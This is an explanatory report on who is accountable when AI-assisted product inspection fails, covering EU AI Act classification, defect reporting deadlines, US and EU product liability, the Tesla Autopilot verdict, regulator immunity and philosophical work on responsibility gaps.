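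Drapeau argues that a qualified person must make the final decision, whatever regulators choose. This relies heavily on reviewers, and both IFPMA and Drapeau accept that automation bias is a problem. He would qualify a reviewer only for a particular task and system version, after testing whether the reviewer can spot specific faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure.

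A ban on a type of model is simple for inspectors to enforce, which is some advantage while companies have little evidence to offer. But it applies equally to a language model that makes the only check on a batch and one whose errors a later measurement would catch. The FDA's draft guidance distinguishes between these cases by rating a model's influence separately from the consequences of a mistake.

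### Which inspection systems are high-risk under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act applies its main safety duties to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must require an assessment by an outside body.

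The Commission's examples of a safety function include detecting worn parts whose failure could hurt someone. A July 2026 amendment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for aspects of quality control and similar functions unrelated to safety. It still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a vendor can't escape the duties just by calling a safety check "quality control".

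But a safety component has to be part of something else, and a camera that inspects brakes on an assembly line never becomes part of the car. Many factory inspection systems therefore probably fall outside the category. The following table applies the rules to four hypothetical systems.

| System | Probable position |
|---|---|
| AI in an elevator that detects worn safety parts | High-risk, if the elevator needs an outside assessment |
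| AI on a train that detects worn brakes | High-risk in name, but most of the Act's duties do not apply directly |
| Factory camera that checks brakes | Probably not a component of the car; rules for machinery may apply |
| Factory camera that checks vials | Medicines are not among the listed products; drug manufacturing rules apply |

The Act leaves most requirements for trains, cars and certain other products to the laws of each sector. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that lawmakers agreed to do the same for AI in machinery. A second route to high-risk status covers stand-alone systems, including safety components used to run road traffic or supply water, gas and electricity. Railways are not on that list. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice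 can settle what the Act means.

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it, override its output and stop it. The company using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These provisions give reviewers the means to intervene, but a company could meet them without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch.

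The system must also record events automatically, and both provider and user must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a product that lasts for years. If a brake part cracks two years after inspection, the company may have lawfully deleted the log. American drug manufacturers must keep a batch's production records for at least a year after the batch expires, or about four years for a vial with a three-year shelf life.

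None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament, lawmakers postponed them so that the necessary standards would be ready. They begin on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Companies that provide or use AI already have a general duty to take steps to improve their staff's understanding of it, but the July amendment clarifies that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

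### Deadlines for reporting a defect

American companies already face short deadlines for reporting a dangerous product, whether a person or a program found the problem.

| Product | What starts the clock | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and their equipment | The company determines that a defect is related to safety | 5 working days, to NHTSA |
| Consumer products | The company obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a reportable defect or risk | 24 hours, to the CPSC |
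| Approved drugs | The company receives information about certain quality problems, such as a distributed batch that fails its specification | 3 working days, to the FDA |

NHTSA's position, based on older court decisions involving General Motors, is that the time limit under the vehicle rule starts when a manufacturer concludes that a defect affects safety, or when it should have reached that conclusion. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the duty by putting off the decision.

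The CPSC's regulations are more detailed. A company that isn't sure whether it must report may investigate, ordinarily for no more than ten working days. The agency considers a company to have information once an employee who could reasonably be expected to understand its significance receives it. The agency normally allows at most five working days for the information to reach whoever is responsible for reporting. It also treats the company as knowing whatever it would have learned by checking complaints with reasonable care.

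### What General Motors knew

A company can hold all the evidence of a defect without anyone there putting it together, as happened with the General Motors ignition switch. GM's engineers knew by 2005 that the key could turn too easily and stall a moving car. Other employees knew that airbags had failed to inflate in crashes. For years, most of them didn't realize that turning the key out of the "run" position also disabled the airbags.

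A Wisconsin state trooper worked out the connection in 2007 while investigating a fatal crash. GM had his report on file but did not act on it. In 2006, the engineer responsible for the switch had approved a stronger version without changing the part number. When GM investigators later tried to understand why newer cars had fewer problems, the records listed the same switch. An engineer working for a dead driver's family took switches apart in 2013 and found the difference. GM began its recall in February 2014.

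Valukas, GM's investigator, found that committees and departments had passed the problem around and nobody had taken responsibility for it. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected 41 million documents to reconstruct who had known what. In May 2014 GM admitted that it had missed the five-day deadline and agreed to a $35 million civil penalty, then the maximum. In 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case. Prosecutors based that case on the narrower facts that some employees understood by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, and that GM did not tell NHTSA for about 20 months.

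Courts disagree on whether a company knows everything its employees collectively know. In 1987 a federal appeals court accepted that it does and upheld Bank of New England's conviction over unreported cash withdrawals. In 2010 another appeals court refused to combine different employees' innocent knowledge to prove that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims. A regulator who only has to show that a company should have known about a defect therefore has an easier case to make than a prosecutor who has to prove fraud.

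### When only the software has the warning

Software that searches all of a company's records could have brought together the trooper's report, the complaints, and the airbag failures. But it would still have had the wrong information about the part number, and somebody would have had to read the result if it had found the connection.

Suppose software at an appliance maker flags a pattern of complaints about burning smells from a heater on Monday, March 2, but no employee opens the alert until April 13. If the company obtained the information on March 2, it could take the ordinary ten working days to investigate and would have to report by March 17. If it obtained the information only when the employee read the alert, the deadline would be April 28, and people would go on using the heater for those extra six weeks.

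No court appears to have decided which date starts the reporting period. The CPSC's rule refers to an official or employee, which software is not. But the company would have to explain why nobody read the alert for six weeks, and the agency could treat the company as knowing what it would have learned by reading the alert promptly. The period would then start shortly after March 2, perhaps the next working day.

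A good argument for this result is that if a clerk had read the complaints and recognized the danger, the clerk's knowledge would probably have counted. A company shouldn't gain six weeks by replacing the clerk with a program. It also shouldn't gain time by setting the alert threshold so high that its software rarely flags anything, since that would amount to refusing to decide whether there is a danger.

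An alert is still weaker evidence than a clerk's considered judgment. A carmaker's software might monitor 2,000 combinations of car model and part, four of which have a safety defect. If it flags all four and 2% of the rest, only four of its 44 alerts (9%) are right. A rule that treated every alert as knowledge of a defect would flood NHTSA with false reports and encourage companies to turn the software off. Investigating the alerts is more manageable. At a day each, they would take one analyst about two months, and the company could start with the most dangerous parts.

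An alert should usually start the period in which the company must investigate, rather than count as proof that it knew of a defect. The log will record when the alert appeared, who opened it and what they did next. If GM had had such a log, Valukas would have had less to reconstruct, and GM would have found it harder to explain the delay.

Software can also close a complaint without alerting anyone, for example by filing a report of a burning smell under "customer preference". The log then contains only the wrong category. Whether the company should have known about the danger depends on whether reasonable care required it to check a sample of the complaints the software had closed. If the product can start a fire, a regulator would have good grounds to say that it did.

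## Who pays when an automated decision causes harm?

The factory's automated inspection passed the 40 cracked brake parts. Suppose one of them breaks on the road and injures a driver, whose losses come to $2 million. In the United States, she could consider claims against four parties.

| Defendant | What she would have to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the part or the car | The part left the factory cracked, and the crack caused the crash | Usually none, if the part survives |
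| Vendor of the inspection system | The vendor was careless, or its software was a defective product | She never dealt with the vendor, and courts disagree on whether software is a product |
| Company that employs the reviewer | The reviewer or the company was careless | Missing one defect doesn't prove carelessness |
| Regulator | An official was careless in a way the law lets people sue over | Government immunity |

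### Why the manufacturer usually pays

Most states apply strict liability to manufacturing defects. If a part leaves the factory in worse condition than its design calls for and injures someone, the manufacturer owes compensation even if it was careful. This holds whether a camera, an AI agent or a human inspector missed the defect. A few states, including Michigan and Virginia, instead require proof that the manufacturer was careless or broke a warranty.

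The reasoning behind strict liability goes back to *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which a bottle broke in a waitress's hand. She could not show what had gone wrong, and an engineer testified that the glass company's tests were almost infallible. Most of the California Supreme Court let the jury infer carelessness, but Justice Roger Traynor thought the manufacturer should pay even if it had not been careless, because it could best prevent such injuries and could spread their cost among its customers. The court adopted strict liability in 1963. Traynor's argument applies at least as well to automated inspection, since an injured driver knows even less about a car factory's software than the waitress knew about testing glass.

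If a crash destroys the allegedly defective part, some courts let the jury infer a defect from the way the product failed. Rabb (2026) reports in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017.

Faulty designs are harder for an injured person to prove. Florida courts use two tests, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An inspection system that compares parts with a bad design will correctly pass every part that matches it, so its records won't help the injured person much.

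### What proof of fault adds

If the driver can also prove fault, she may receive punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating her. Florida generally requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and usually limits the award to three times her compensation, or $6 million here. She would have a good case if the log shows that a manager raised the threshold before a deadline, knowing that cracked parts would get through. An honest mistake in setting the threshold probably wouldn't be enough.

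Even a sensible inspection threshold can look bad in court. In a 1981 case over the Ford Pinto, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, partly because Ford knew of inexpensive ways to make the fuel tank safer and decided against them to save money. A company that sets its threshold by weighing false rejections against missed defects also puts a price on injuries. Every threshold implies such a price, but jurors may react badly to seeing it written down, especially if it is low.

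A late recall can be another sign of fault. American courts generally don't hold a company liable just for failing to recall a product, unless an agency ordered the recall or the company carried one out carelessly. But many states require a company to warn customers once a reasonable company would have done so. If the factory's managers learned of the cracks on March 1 and gave no warning before the driver crashed on March 15, their silence would strengthen her claim for punitive damages. It wouldn't increase her compensation, because strict liability already covers that.

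### The vendor and the reviewer

The driver has less reason to sue the vendor if the manufacturer can pay. If the manufacturer is bankrupt, she could sue the vendor under a rule that many states apply to companies whose services protect other people. A company that performs such a service carelessly can be liable to an injured stranger if it increased the danger, took over a duty its customer owed the stranger, or led someone to rely on its work. The driver's claim would therefore be stronger if the factory had stopped its other checks because it trusted the vendor's system.

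She would still have to prove that the vendor was careless. If the vendor honestly advertised a 2% miss rate, one missed crack wouldn't be enough, because some misses were expected. Her case would be stronger if she could show that the vendor had exaggerated its test results, or had known that a software update hid cracks and told nobody.

The reviewer usually works for the manufacturer, which is liable for its employees' carelessness at work and already owes the injured person compensation. If an outside firm supplies the reviewers, the rule about protective services could apply to it too. The firm may be more at fault than the reviewer if it allows only a few seconds for each part.

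### Is software a product in American law?

If strict product liability applied to the vendor's software, the driver would not have to prove that the vendor was careless. But courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

Recent cases about chatbots and social media differ on whether product liability applies to software. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let a claim over a chatbot's design proceed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) reports that the judge rejected the argument that software can never be a product. According to Mondaq, the product question remained open after the ruling, and the case settled before the court decided whether the design was defective. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California jury found Meta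 and YouTube negligent in March 2026, but the court had declined to extend product liability to their platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In another set of cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", the National Law Review reports.

None of these cases involved inspection software. A vendor that sells a camera with the software installed might have more trouble arguing that it provides only a service. The driver would still have to show that the system was defective, and a system that performs as well as the vendor promised may not be defective.

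Congress has not settled who pays. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would create federal product liability rules for AI systems. People could sue developers over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties or unreasonably dangerous defects. The bill would also restrict unfair liability waivers, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, which still listed the bill as "introduced" in August 2026. It will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

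Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing bills that also cover company liability.

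### What contracts do with the loss

After paying the driver, the manufacturer may try to recover that money and the cost of the recall from its vendor. American courts often don't let one business sue another for negligence over a purely financial loss, so the claim for recall costs will depend largely on the contract. Software contracts commonly exclude indirect losses and limit the vendor's total liability, often to a year's fees. Courts generally enforce these terms between businesses, though not usually in cases of fraud.

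Suppose the vendor charges $200,000 a year and limits its liability to that amount. A bad update then leads to a $20 million recall and the driver's $2 million claim. The vendor owes the manufacturer at most $200,000, less than 1% of the total. The limit doesn't bind the driver, who never signed the contract.

The limit also affects how much the vendor will spend on safety. If better testing reduced the yearly chance of this failure from 2% to 1%, it would save $220,000 a year on average, but only $2,000 of that would be the vendor's savings on payments to the manufacturer. The vendor may still do the testing to protect its reputation, or because the manufacturer pays for it. Without a limit, a small vendor might go bankrupt long before it had paid $22 million.

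Some vendors leave even more of the risk with customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses its AI agent causes.

### The EU's new product liability rules

In Europe, the driver would soon have a clearer claim against the vendor. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies strict liability to software as well as physical products. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. The original text said December 9, which left a one-day gap between the old and new rules, and lawmakers corrected it in May. If a company sells a brake part in November 2026 and it breaks in 2030, the old rules from 1985 still apply.

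EU countries have until December 9 to write the directive into national law, so it is too early to say how many will miss the deadline. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

Any individual, whether a buyer or a bystander, can claim for death, physical injury or medically recognized psychological harm. Claims can also cover the loss or corruption of data not used for work, and damage to property other than the defective product, unless that property is used only for work. An insurer that has taken over a victim's claim can sue, and so can a group acting for several victims where national law allows it. The factory couldn't use the directive to recover its recall costs, because the directive does not cover a company's purely financial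 losses.

The inspection vendor's liability is less certain than the brake maker's. Under the directive, the maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product, but the factory's camera is not a component of the car. The driver would have to argue that the inspection software was itself a defective product and that its defect caused her injury. The directive helps her by requiring a court to consider any failure to prevent damage when it decides whether a product meant to prevent that damage was defective. However, a missed crack doesn't necessarily prove a defect.

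An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its images and threshold records. The court can take steps to protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.

The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these apply:

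- The company fails to disclose the evidence it was required to.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If she establishes a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. This could help her considerably in countries such as Germany, where a party normally has to convince the judge that a fact is true, not just probable. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

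With a visible crack, she needs little of this against the brake maker. The presumptions matter more against the vendor, whose model she can't examine herself. But the right to compensation normally lasts ten years from the sale, and the vendor may lawfully delete its logs long before then. It may then have nothing to disclose, and the presumption for withholding evidence might not apply.

A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may remove this defense. The defense depends on the general state of knowledge, not on what the company's own equipment could detect. For example, a factory whose camera could not detect a crack could not use this defense if an ordinary X-ray would have shown it.

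Companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under the directive. They can still divide the cost among themselves as national law allows. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can also agree in advance not to seek repayment from that company.

### The liability rules Europe dropped

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion to the directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered fault-based claims against companies that use AI as well as those that make it. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

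The dispute over the withdrawal resumed in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a center-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, another socialist MEP, discussed how difficult it is to assign responsibility among the many companies that contribute to an AI system.

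The charger comparison is weaker than it sounds, because under the new directive a software maker will be strictly liable for injuries from defective software, just as a charger maker is for a defective charger. The larger problem with Kokalari's argument is that the AI Act doesn't compensate victims. It sets rules for preventing harm and lets regulators fine companies, and its high-risk duties do not apply yet. The withdrawal matters most for losses that the new directive leaves out, such as discrimination by a hiring program. It makes little difference to someone injured by a cracked brake part, who can sue the manufacturer without proving fault.

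### Benavides v. Tesla

No jury appears to have divided fault between a human reviewer and an inspection system. The closest example is a car crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

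In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Reuters (2025) reported that the jury set the victims' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla owed about $243 million in total, including $42.57 million for its share of the losses. McGee was not a defendant and did not have to pay his share of the verdict, although he had settled separately with the victims. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

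The plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like that one, monitored their attention with a camera, and braked for obstacles outside the lane. They also said Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. The Chamber of Commerce, which supports Tesla in its appeal, replies that these features weren't standard in 2019 and that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety systems. It warns that companies may leave out helpful technology if adding it exposes them to claims that they should have added more.

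This is a fair concern, but it doesn't address the claim that Tesla's marketing had led McGee to trust the system too much. The argument about monitoring the driver could also apply to inspection. If a vendor knows that reviewers approve its system's verdicts without checking them, an injured person might argue that the vendor should have designed the system to check that reviewers were paying attention.

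In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal was pending in July, and no decision appears to have followed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive damages.

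Much of the money depends on what Florida's three-to-one limit multiplies:

| Approach | Maximum punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Three times all the victims' losses, as the trial judge held | $387 million, so the $200 million stands | $242.6 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share, as the Chamber suggests the Constitution may require | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |

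The new European directive would divide the loss differently, because a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a court found the car defective and put the losses at the same $129 million, Tesla would owe all of it and could then try to recover part from McGee. However, European courts usually award much less for such injuries, and most don't award punitive damages.

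The case is an imperfect guide to factory inspection because McGee was Tesla's customer. If the brake factory's own employee had overlooked the crack, the factory would be liable for that employee's share too. A split like the one in Florida is more likely between a manufacturer and its vendor. If a Florida jury found the vendor 30% responsible for the driver's $2 million loss, the manufacturer would owe her $1.4 million. If the vendor were bankrupt, she might never collect the other $600,000.

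The case also shows why access to evidence matters. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. In October 2025, Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. A factory that withholds its inspection records could face similar sanctions.

### Can the regulator be sued?

The injured driver has little chance of winning a claim against a regulator, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA doesn't routinely inspect their factories. A patient who received an underfilled vial from a plant that the FDA had skipped inspecting would have a stronger claim, though still a difficult one.

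The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government when its employees' carelessness injures them, if a private person would be liable in similar circumstances. It doesn't allow strict liability, punitive damages, or claims over "discretionary" decisions, even bad ones.

In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this protection to inspection. A fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 had killed most of the people on board in 1973. The victims' families and the airline argued that federal officials had carelessly certified the plane even though its trash bin did not meet fire safety standards. The officials had left most of the checking to manufacturers and spot-checked their work. The court unanimously held that the government was immune both for choosing this system, which was a policy decision about how to use limited staff, and for how officials carried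 out the spot checks.

*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limited that protection. Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from an oral vaccine when he was two months old. His family said that one agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving required safety data, and that another had released a batch that failed the safety standards. The court let the case continue because an official who must follow a specific rule has no discretion to break it. If the rule leaves a choice, the government is immune only if it is the kind of choice that involves public policy. The court did not decide whether anyone had been careless.

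An agency's decision to use an AI model to choose which plants to inspect looks much like the decision in *Varig*. The government would probably be immune if its staff followed the model and skipped a plant that turned out to be dangerous. But under the manual for the FDA's older model, every plant that has never had a routine inspection goes on the inspection list, whatever its score. If staff left such a plant off because an AI tool rated it low-risk, the patient could argue that they broke a specific rule, as in *Berkovitz*. The government might reply that the manual is only guidance, or that being on the list doesn't guarantee a visit by a particular date.

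The hardest case may be an official who approves the model's list without reading it. In *Coulthurst v. United States* (2000), a prisoner was hurt when the cable on an exercise machine broke. A federal appeals court held that the government would not be immune if an inspector had been lazy or inattentive, since laziness isn't a policy choice. A patient could make the same argument about the unread list. The government would probably say that it had decided how much staff time to spend checking the model, which sounds more like a policy choice. The patient would also need to identify a careless federal employee, because the law doesn't cover mistakes by a contractor that built the model.

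These rulings give agencies an awkward incentive to keep their inspection rules vague, because it is easier to show that an official broke a specific rule. An FDA investigator who covered only two of a drug factory's systems in a standard inspection, which requires at least four, might have broken a binding rule. If the investigator covered the same two systems on a one-day visit, which apparently has no minimum, they may not have broken any rule, even if the defect was in a system they skipped.

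## How should accountability be divided?

An injured patient can usually make the manufacturer pay without showing that anyone behaved badly. Philosophers have disagreed for two decades about the separate question of whether anyone deserves blame.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between different actions. If someone uses a candle properly and it burns down the house, that person is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning from experience, because its behavior depends partly on data that the manufacturer never saw, and the user can't predict it either. Matthias concludes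 that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of what such machines do.

One of his examples resembles product inspection. A neural network looks for cancer cells in images of lung tissue, and its designers have accepted more false alarms so that it misses fewer cancers. He thinks the programmer isn't to blame for a false alarm if people knew the machine's limits beforehand. He also rejects the idea that an expert should confirm each diagnosis, because the machine is meant for places that have no expert.

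The argument is weaker for a camera model that stops learning before a factory installs it. Nobody can predict which cracked vials the model will pass, but the factory can measure how many it passes. Matthias anticipates this reply and says that a statistic can't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. But in inspection, people choose the error rate. A manager who accepts a 2% miss rate on 1,000 defective vials has decided to let about 20 get past the machine. The manager should be able to defend that decision even without having foreseen which vials they would be.

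In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) defines a responsibility gap as a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed because the system acted autonomously. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce its risks. She is clearly to blame if it injures someone, even though she can't predict what it will do. A gap could therefore exist only where nobody was careless or malicious, and he thinks that people who worry about gaps haven't said when that happens. He adds that such gaps wouldn't encourage carelessness, because careless people would still deserve blame.

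One possible case in inspection is a factory that tests its model well and sets a sensible threshold, but still lets one cracked vial through. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that, but the same would be true if a careful human inspector had missed the crack, so the machine's autonomy isn't the reason. A system that keeps learning in use, such as one that gradually learns to accept the damage from a worn tool, is closer to what Matthias had in mind. Even then, somebody decided to let it keep learning and could have tested it daily with known defects.

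Other philosophers also deny that there is a responsibility gap. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2021) argues that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) argues that some harms are blameless and that blame for the others falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real question is whether people keep a machine's risk at an acceptable level. This approach suits inspection well because a factory can measure that risk.

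In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) accepts that responsibility gaps exist but thinks some are welcome, because machines can relieve people of choices in which every option is bad. Whether to recall a medicine that patients can't replace might be such a choice. But handing it to a machine seems unwise, because patients need somebody who can explain the decision and reverse it.

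Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a gap which troubles nobody isn't a gap. The dispute is partly about what counts as a gap. An injured patient would still want compensation after a blameless error, and Königs allows that a company might fairly owe it without deserving blame.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ideas, one about knowledge and one about control. Both problems could easily occur in a factory. If the logs are missing, somebody may be at fault without anyone being able to show who. A reviewer may also have to answer for the verdicts without having control over the threshold, which only a manager can change.

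### Too many people, or the wrong one

Königs deliberately leaves out cases where many people contribute to a harm, but these are the usual cases in inspection. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the problem of many hands. Blaming individuals may punish people who couldn't have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organization treats all its members alike, whatever each of them did.

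He thinks individuals can still answer for more than they usually admit. Someone who says "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is making an excuse that every colleague could also make, which would leave nobody responsible. An executive who didn't foresee a particular error may also be at fault for ignoring conditions that made errors of that kind likely, such as rewards for speed. But the harm can be much larger than all the individual faults put together, as when several small oversights lead to an oil spill.

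Thompson therefore wants organizations to name in advance the people whose job is to find and correct flaws in how the organization works. If they neglect that job, everyone will know whom to blame. These overseers should be independent and know the organization well, but the two requirements conflict because much of that knowledge comes from colleagues they depend on.

Software gives people more ways to avoid accountability. Developers can call bugs unavoidable, staff can blame the computer, and vendors can disclaim liability in their license terms.

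Blame can also fall on one person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for one of the crucial water levels, and the operators, thinking there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports stressed human error, although managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish argues that others had at least as much control as the operators, whose mistakes she doesn't deny.

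In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A prosecutor decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

An essay published by AIhub points out that the nearby human also does much of the work of preventing failures, while the AI gets the credit. Suppose a machine misses 20 defective vials and a reviewer catches 12 of them. The manager sees only eight complaints, concludes that the machine is excellent, and gives the reviewer less time.

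### How people assign blame

Experiments offer some support for Elish's idea, though the effect may be small. Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) asked Americans about fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

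In the first two studies, when only one driver made a mistake, people rated that driver about 60 points more harshly than the other, whether it was a person or a machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, people rated the human more harshly than the machine.

| Study | Participants compared | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 786 | 16.9 |
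| 2. Repeat with other cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between hitting one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic news article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. News article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

Machines were also judged less harshly when their partner was human. In the first study, a machine that failed to correct the main driver scored 68 when that driver was another machine and 53 when it was a person, even though the machine behaved the same way in both cases.

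Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers. Their largest and most representative study gives less reason for concern, because the difference it found, 2.6 points out of 100, would rarely decide a verdict. The Florida jury in the Tesla case blamed the driver more than the company but still punished the company heavily.

A later experiment, reported by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in 2025, was closer to inspection. Mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if it had missed it too. Telling them how often the system raised false alarms made them more lenient toward the radiologist. A factory reviewer who passes a vial that the machine rejected may therefore take a bigger legal risk than one who passes a defective vial that the machine also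 passed. This gives reviewers another reason to agree with the machine.

### Four schemes

The table compares four ways to divide accountability for an automated inspection.

| Scheme | Whom it motivates | Whom it may treat unfairly | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person signs for each decision | The signer | A signer without the time or authority to act | Give the job to a junior employee |
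| Strict liability for the company that delegates | The manufacturer | A manufacturer whose vendor misled it | Run the factory through a subsidiary with few assets |
| Liability shared with the vendor according to control | Both companies | A victim who can't collect one company's share | Shift control on paper, or hide test results |
| Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund | Companies whose premiums depend on their record | Careful companies that pay for careless ones | Report fewer defects to keep premiums low |

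A signature is useful only if the signer can change something. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it well, and that employers should protect reviewers' attention and skills. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that people who approve important decisions should give their reasons in their own words. Written reasons are harder to fake than a ticked box, but reviewers couldn't write them for each of a million vials. It makes more sense for someone senior to sign for the threshold and for the time reviewers get, which would be a narrow version of the job Thompson proposes.

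Insurance suits accidents that are nobody's fault, and Matthias mentions that societies already use insurance and taxes to spread the cost of such accidents. The United States has a fund that compensates people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

### One failure under each scheme

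Suppose a factory fills a million vials a year, and 1,000 of them have cracks that can let in bacteria. A vendor sells the factory a camera-based AI model with an advertised miss rate of 2%. The vendor knows from its own tests that the model is bad at finding cracks near the neck, which makes the true rate 10%, but tells nobody.

The manufacturer then raises the threshold to cut false rejections, which doubles the true miss rate to 20%. A reviewer looks at every image the model passes, but has only three seconds for each and catches 20% of the missed cracks. With ten seconds, the reviewer would catch 60%. The regulator has replaced its usual inspection with a one-day visit.

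| Situation | Missed by the model | Sold to hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 200 | 160 |
| The vendor had fixed the weakness | 50 | 40 |
| The manufacturer had kept the old threshold | 100 | 80 |
| The reviewer had ten seconds | 200 | 80 |
| All three | 20 | 8 |

If each cracked vial causes $50,000 of harm on average, the total harm is $8 million. The manufacturer saved only about $93,000. About $35,000 of that came from cutting false rejections from 1% to 0.3%, at $5 a vial, and about $58,000 came from giving the reviewer three seconds instead of ten, at a wage of $30 an hour.

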